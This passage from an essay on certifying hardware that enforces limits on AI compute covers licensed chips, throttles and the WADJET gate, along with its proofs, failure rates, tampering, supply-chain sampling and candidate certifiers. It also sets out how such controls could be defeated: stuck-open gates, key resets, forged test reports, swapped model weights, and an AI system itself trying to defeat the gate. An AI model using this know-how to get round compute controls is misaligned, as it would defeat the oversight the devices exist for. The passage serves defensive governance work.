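Another group of proposals relies on licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each disabling its part of the logic when the licence runs out. In another scheme, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of normal performance. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) adds a budget to the licence. People outside the hardware would judge whether the AI system had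 done harm before they renewed the licence.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip down gradually. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the capacity of a shared cache to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent while a language model processed a prompt, but had almost no effect while it wrote the answer. Making the same cache respond more slowly mainly reduced performance while the model wrote the answer. A certificate for "80 per cent throttling" would therefore have to state the workload, because the reduction depends on it, just as a valve controller's failure rate depends on its configuration. Ma and Forzani leave open how anyone would detect that an AI system needs slowing down.

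The Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security used security features already present in some chips to demonstrate how the owner of a valuable model could lease it to a customer it did not trust. But Petrie and Aarne point out that this kind of software can provide evidence of what ran on a chip without preventing the developer from running something else.

The table compares these proposals with WADJET, the prototype described next.

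| Device | What it would block or limit | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provable contract | Programs without a valid proof | The proof checker, the specification and the physical hardware |
| Guarantee processor | Computations outside its rules, such as oversized training runs | The enclosure, the clock, the supply chain and the people who sign updates |
| Licensed chip | Use after the licence runs out | The licence issuer and the chip's clock or usage counter |
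| Throttle | Fast operation, once something triggers it | The detector, and that nobody has altered the chip |
| WADJET gate | Jobs that a separate authority has not approved | The authority, the secret key, the gate's own configuration and control of its reset |

### A gate that admits only authorised jobs

An accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations, normally runs any job the software gives it. The software writes a few numbers into the chip's registers, such as the data's location and the matrix sizes, and then sets a start bit. If a faulty or hostile program changes one of those numbers, the accelerator runs the altered job.

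El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, put a gate between the processor and the registers. He built it in an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. Each job goes through four steps:

1. A separate board, the authority, lists the 12 register writes that make up the job, adds a sequence number and encrypts the list with a secret key. It also attaches a tag that only a holder of the key can calculate.
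2. The ordinary processor passes the sealed job to the gate but can't alter it without spoiling the tag.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a holding buffer and checks the tag. It also checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
4. The gate records the number as used, and only then writes the registers, with the start bit last.

In a software model, El-Hadedy combined the beginning of one approved job with the end of another. When the model checked each write separately, 8,000 of the 11,000 combinations started the accelerator with settings that nobody had approved. A rule that checked the whole job before releasing any of it released none of them.

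In tests on a small development board, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs from a small language model and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. A sealed job took about 13 microseconds to start, compared with 3 without the gate, and the gate added between 0.5 and 1.4 per cent to the running time. The board is very different from a data-centre GPU, and El-Hadedy's aim was to protect an accelerator from its own software. But the same mechanism could enforce a limit on AI if, for example, a regulator controlled the authority.

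### The claims a certificate would need

A certificate for such a gate would have to support seven separate claims, and no single kind of assessment covers them all.

| Claim | Suitable assessment | Evidence for WADJET |
|---|---|---|
| The gate starts only approved jobs, and each at most once | Formal proof, plus a functional safety review of the development | Proof on the source code, and 35,700 test jobs |
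| Software has no other way to control the accelerator | Design inspection and security evaluation | The address map of the tested chip |
| If the gate breaks, no job starts | Functional safety assessment, with an FMEDA and fault injection | Proof covers bus errors but not broken hardware |
| Tampering disables the accelerator or leaves evidence | Security evaluation, though AI chips lack a suitable standard | Outside its scope |
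| The manufactured chip matches the design | Comparison of design files, sampling and imaging; no established test for a complete chip | Proof stops at the source code |
| Only authorised people can change the key, configuration or rules | Functional safety assessment of change control, plus security evaluation | Assumed |
| The rule makes the AI system safe | No established test | Outside its scope |

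The checking logic has the best evidence. El-Hadedy proved 33 properties of the gate's source code, along with 72 further checks on its buffers, for every possible sequence of inputs. The proof took about 15 seconds. He then ran the planted-flaw test suggested earlier for certifiers, adding 12 faults to the code one at a time, and the proof failed every time, as it should. This result shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the proof would miss fewer than about 22 per cent of faults of that kind. An independent assessor would still need to check whether the 33 properties cover everything the gate has to do, because a proof cannot reveal a missing requirement.

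#### Failures of the gate itself

The proof assumes that the transistors work. If the signal that means "valid tag" became stuck at "yes", approved jobs would run as usual, so nobody would notice that forged ones could run too. This is a dangerous undetected failure, and an FMEDA can estimate its rate.

Take a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each with its own gate, and assume a dangerous undetected failure rate of 1,000 FIT per gate (both figures are invented). If technicians tested every gate once a year, the average number stuck open at any time would be:

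100,000 × 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,760 / 2 = 438

An intruder who could search for open gates would find many. A proof test of this gate is quick, because the authority just sends an altered job and checks that the gate rejects it. With hourly tests, the average number of open gates falls to 0.05, so the data centre would have an open gate only about 5 per cent of the time. The test result would need to reach the authority by a route that prevents hostile software from forging it. In the prototype, software on the ordinary processor reads the result, so a compromised processor could falsely report a pass.

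Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same instructions on several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and comparing the outputs, a technique they take from functional safety. They warn that one compromised processor could then be enough to sabotage the chip.

The safe state, "no job starts", is safe only if stopping the AI system is safe. A hospital or power company that depends on the system might need it to keep running, just as a fire pump must not switch off when its controller fails. The gate also can't interrupt a job that is already running. This hardly matters on the test board, where a typical job lasts a millisecond or two, but a certificate for a different accelerator would have to state how long the longest job can run.

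#### Tampering

El-Hadedy excluded physical attacks. These are the main concern for a device that restricts its owner, because the owner can take the chip to a laboratory.

Petrie and Aarne propose surrounding the chip with sensors and destroying it if anyone breaks in, perhaps with a surge from charged capacitors or by permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses. They suggest a process like FIPS 140-3 for certifying the guarantee processor. But they found only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, and they think state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures. A modern AI chip also gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release while still keeping probes out. Petrie and colleagues say that standards for tamper protection on AI chips do not yet exist and that their absence holds back adoption.

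A security laboratory would naturally concentrate on attacks that the sensors miss, but a functional safety assessor would also ask about false alarms. If the self-destruct mechanism fired by mistake at a rate of 1,000 FIT, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have 0.1 false alarms an hour and lose two or three expensive chips a day. Its owner would soon want to turn the sensors off.

#### From the design to the chip

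El-Hadedy's proof applies to the source code, not to the "netlist", the arrangement of physical logic that software tools generate from it. Chip designers routinely use other tools to check that the two are equivalent. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys other ways to check a chip's security. It is much harder to establish that a factory made exactly the chip in the design files.

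Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and taking detailed images of some of the chips. If a factory slipped n bad chips into production and the inspectors always recognised a bad chip in their sample, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

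| Bad chips | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling is thus a good defence against a country trying to train a large model in secret, because that takes thousands of chips. It offers almost no defence against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, as Aarne and Petrie note.

#### Keys, resets and updates

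A reset clears the WADJET gate's key and its memory of past jobs. Anyone who could reset the chip and load a different key would therefore control the accelerator completely, and El-Hadedy leaves it to the surrounding system to prevent this. An assessor should verify that the surrounding system does prevent it, because the TRITON attack got as far as it did partly because someone had left a key switch in the wrong position.

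Petrie and Aarne would require a minimum number of approved parties to sign each update, and each operating licence to specify the oldest permitted firmware version. This would be a considerable improvement on the version lists for safety controllers, which depend on somebody at the plant reading them.

The certifier could hold one of the keys. The device would then reject uncertified firmware if a manufacturer shipped it by mistake, as Rockwell once did. But urgent security fixes would have to wait for the certifier, and its key would become a target for thieves. Requiring the certifier's signature only for changes to the checking logic might be a reasonable compromise.

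#### Whether the rule is any good

The gate fixes the addresses and sizes of each job but does not check the data at those addresses. The ordinary software supplies the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A dangerous model with layers of the same size could therefore run under approvals meant for a harmless one. El-Hadedy recommends separate protection for the data, and a certificate would have to make that protection a condition of use.

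Even with perfect control over the data, the hardware could not determine what a user intends to do with an AI system's output. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a system that searches software for security flaws, which the user may plan to repair or exploit. A limit on computation applies regardless of intent, but computation is only an indirect measure of danger, since a small model may be harmful and a large one harmless.

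Certifiers of safety controllers leave the hazard analysis to the plant's engineers, who can calculate the pressure at which a vessel bursts. Nobody can similarly calculate how much a given limit on computation reduces the risk from an AI system. A certifier could therefore honestly attest that the device blocks unapproved jobs, but not that the AI system is safe.

### What certifiers already do with AI

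Functional safety certifiers offer AI services, but mostly for assessing AI systems and products that contain them, rather than devices that enforce limits on AI. exida's *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Services* include hazard analysis for products that contain a learned model, tests of the model in the complete system, and monitoring for a decline in its performance. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of the TÜV companies, develops tests for AI systems. UL Solutions offers services based on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that covers inadequate outputs as well as ordinary faults.

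In one pilot project, exida set out to assess a radar from the Irish company Provizio that uses machine learning in its safety-critical path. The plan included a conventional FMEDA, software tests, and a review of the learned parts. Provizio was seeking certification to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars.

Certifiers still have little formal basis for this work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), or TR 5469, offers engineers, certifiers and regulators guidance on AI in safety functions. In slides from 2025, exida explained that it contains no requirements, so a product cannot comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. exida also said that its content will become requirements in the next version of IEC 61508. ISO and the IEC have also been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements. Until certifiers have such requirements, each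 must largely decide for itself what counts as enough evidence.

The accreditation that ANAB (2026) granted to exida includes validating software to Part 3 of IEC 61508, fault injection, and work on machinery and road vehicles. These are the right skills for the conventional parts of a robot or car, but they do not by themselves show that a laboratory can judge a trained model.

Certifying the WADJET gate would require very different expertise from certifying the radar. The radar's assessors must decide whether the training data represent the roads on which it will operate, which cannot be proved. The gate contains no machine learning, and its logic is simple enough for a solver to check in seconds, so a functional safety engineer could understand it without any knowledge of AI. The gate is difficult to certify because clever people, and perhaps a clever AI system, would be trying to defeat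 it. Its certifier would therefore need experience of attacking secure chips, and experience with learned components would be of little use.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Access to designs | Acceptance by rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety bodies | Strong on failures and changes, weaker on attacks | Manufacturer pays and chooses | Good, under confidentiality agreements | Good for ordinary products, doubtful here |
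| Security laboratories in a government scheme | Strong on attacks, weaker on safe failure | Manufacturer pays, but an agency reviews the work | Good | Mainly among allies |
| Public regulator | Would need to recruit specialists | Independent of the manufacturer, not of politics | Can be compulsory | Poor |
| AI auditing organisations | Strong on models and company controls, weak on hardware | Audited company usually pays | Depends on the contract | Unproven |
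| International inspectorate | Would have to start from nothing | Member states watch each other | Depends on the treaty | Best |

Functional safety bodies are good at finding out what happens when a part breaks, and they are used to handling confidential designs and tracking versions. But they don't usually assess resistance to state attackers. The Tricon CX's certificate, for example, is for Security Level 1. They also depend on their customers for income. exida describes itself as an employee-owned company funded by fees for its services. UL Solutions sells both AI safety certification and advice on using AI responsibly, according to I-Connect007's *UL Solutions Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Safety Certification Services*. Only a few companies design leading AI chips, so each would be a very large customer.

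**Security laboratories** under Common Criteria or FIPS 140-3 look like the best existing choice for use within one country or among allies. They have experience attacking products, though the ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities show that their certificate would not guarantee security. They would need help from functional safety assessors with random failures, false alarms and the safe state.

Their weakness is that other countries may not accept their certificates. China and Russia do not belong to the agreement under which governments recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Whether or not the suspicions are justified, a Chinese official would be unlikely to rely on an American certificate for a device that could switch off Chinese chips.

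**A public regulator** could demand access to designs by law and would not need to please the manufacturer. The US government has begun to build some relevant expertise. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government access to new models to evaluate, but evaluating a model takes different skills from examining a chip. A regulator could instead rely on outside laboratories and observe their work, as the NRC did before it issued Regulatory Guide 1.250.

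**AI auditing organisations** are the least suited to examining hardware, but they may have the most to contribute to judging whether a limit, such as one on training computation, prevents the harm that worries the government. No one can yet test that claim, and judging it takes people who understand what AI systems can do. A chip laboratory is unlikely to employ many of them.

#### What rival states might accept

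Aarne and Petrie conclude that if the United States and China agreed to limit training runs but each feared that the other would cheat, the two countries would eventually need an international body to set a standard design and supervise production. Inspectors from each bloc would be present in the factories, and the body would send chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing facilities. Random assignment would also solve much of the payment problem, because manufacturers could not choose a lenient tester.

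Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the blocs could not agree on a common design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, with both built into every chip. The chip would stop if their outputs differed. The two sides could also put one enclosure inside another. This might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the price of a chip, which seems affordable. However, a government could stop its rival's chips by making its own processor give a different output.

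A formal proof could make a certificate less dependent on trust. Anyone with the design and a proof checker can repeat the check, so a Chinese engineer would not have to trust an American laboratory. This requires an open design, which Petrie and colleagues recommend. WADJET, which the US Army, Navy and Air Force helped to fund, would not currently qualify because its hardware design files are not public. Proof is also least useful for physical defences, which rival states have most reason to suspect. Aarne and Petrie regard these as much harder to verify formally than software or chip logic.

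An inspectorate would take years to recruit staff and agree on procedures, but the hardware would take years too. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. The certifier would have to be involved near the beginning of that period, as in the concept review of a safety controller. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) similarly advises buyers to agree on tamper protection and other features with the chip maker before the design is final, and to provide for an assessment before they accept the chips.

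### Auditors, regulators and notified bodies

Current policy is mostly about companies and models. In September 2026, leading AI developers signed a four-point plan with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plan focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls, and that the United States is keeping to self-regulation. The plan is not legally binding, as Political Wire notes in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

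On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Standards for the internal controls are due only in January, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check against, which gives the companies a good deal of influence over the scope of the work. The remedies tried in Gujarat, such as assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, would fit this situation well, since only six companies would have to agree.

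Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, including a federal regulator for frontier AI and a requirement that the government approve advanced models before their release. By early December 2026, none had become law. A regulator with such powers could also require enforcement devices and decide whose certificates to accept.

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies only for certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of the large general-purpose models that an enforcement device would most likely limit. A gate with fixed logic is not itself an AI system, so the Act's assessments would probably not apply to it, nor would EU machinery law's new category for self-evolving safety components.

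European certifiers are nevertheless developing methods that could be useful. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, is taking part in CertifAI, a project on continuous certification with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act in mind. If certifiers learn to reassess a product with every release, that method would suit an enforcement device that gets frequent security updates.

An audit checks a company's procedures, while certification checks the device itself. An auditor might confirm that a developer has a sound procedure for approving training runs and that its staff follow it, even though a flaw in the gate lets other runs start without approval. A certifier might find no flaw in a gate when the developer's staff approve every job submitted. If the companies ever install such devices, their auditors will need to read the conditions on the certificate, check that the company meets them,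 and find out who holds the keys, as a plant's assessors should do with a safety controller.
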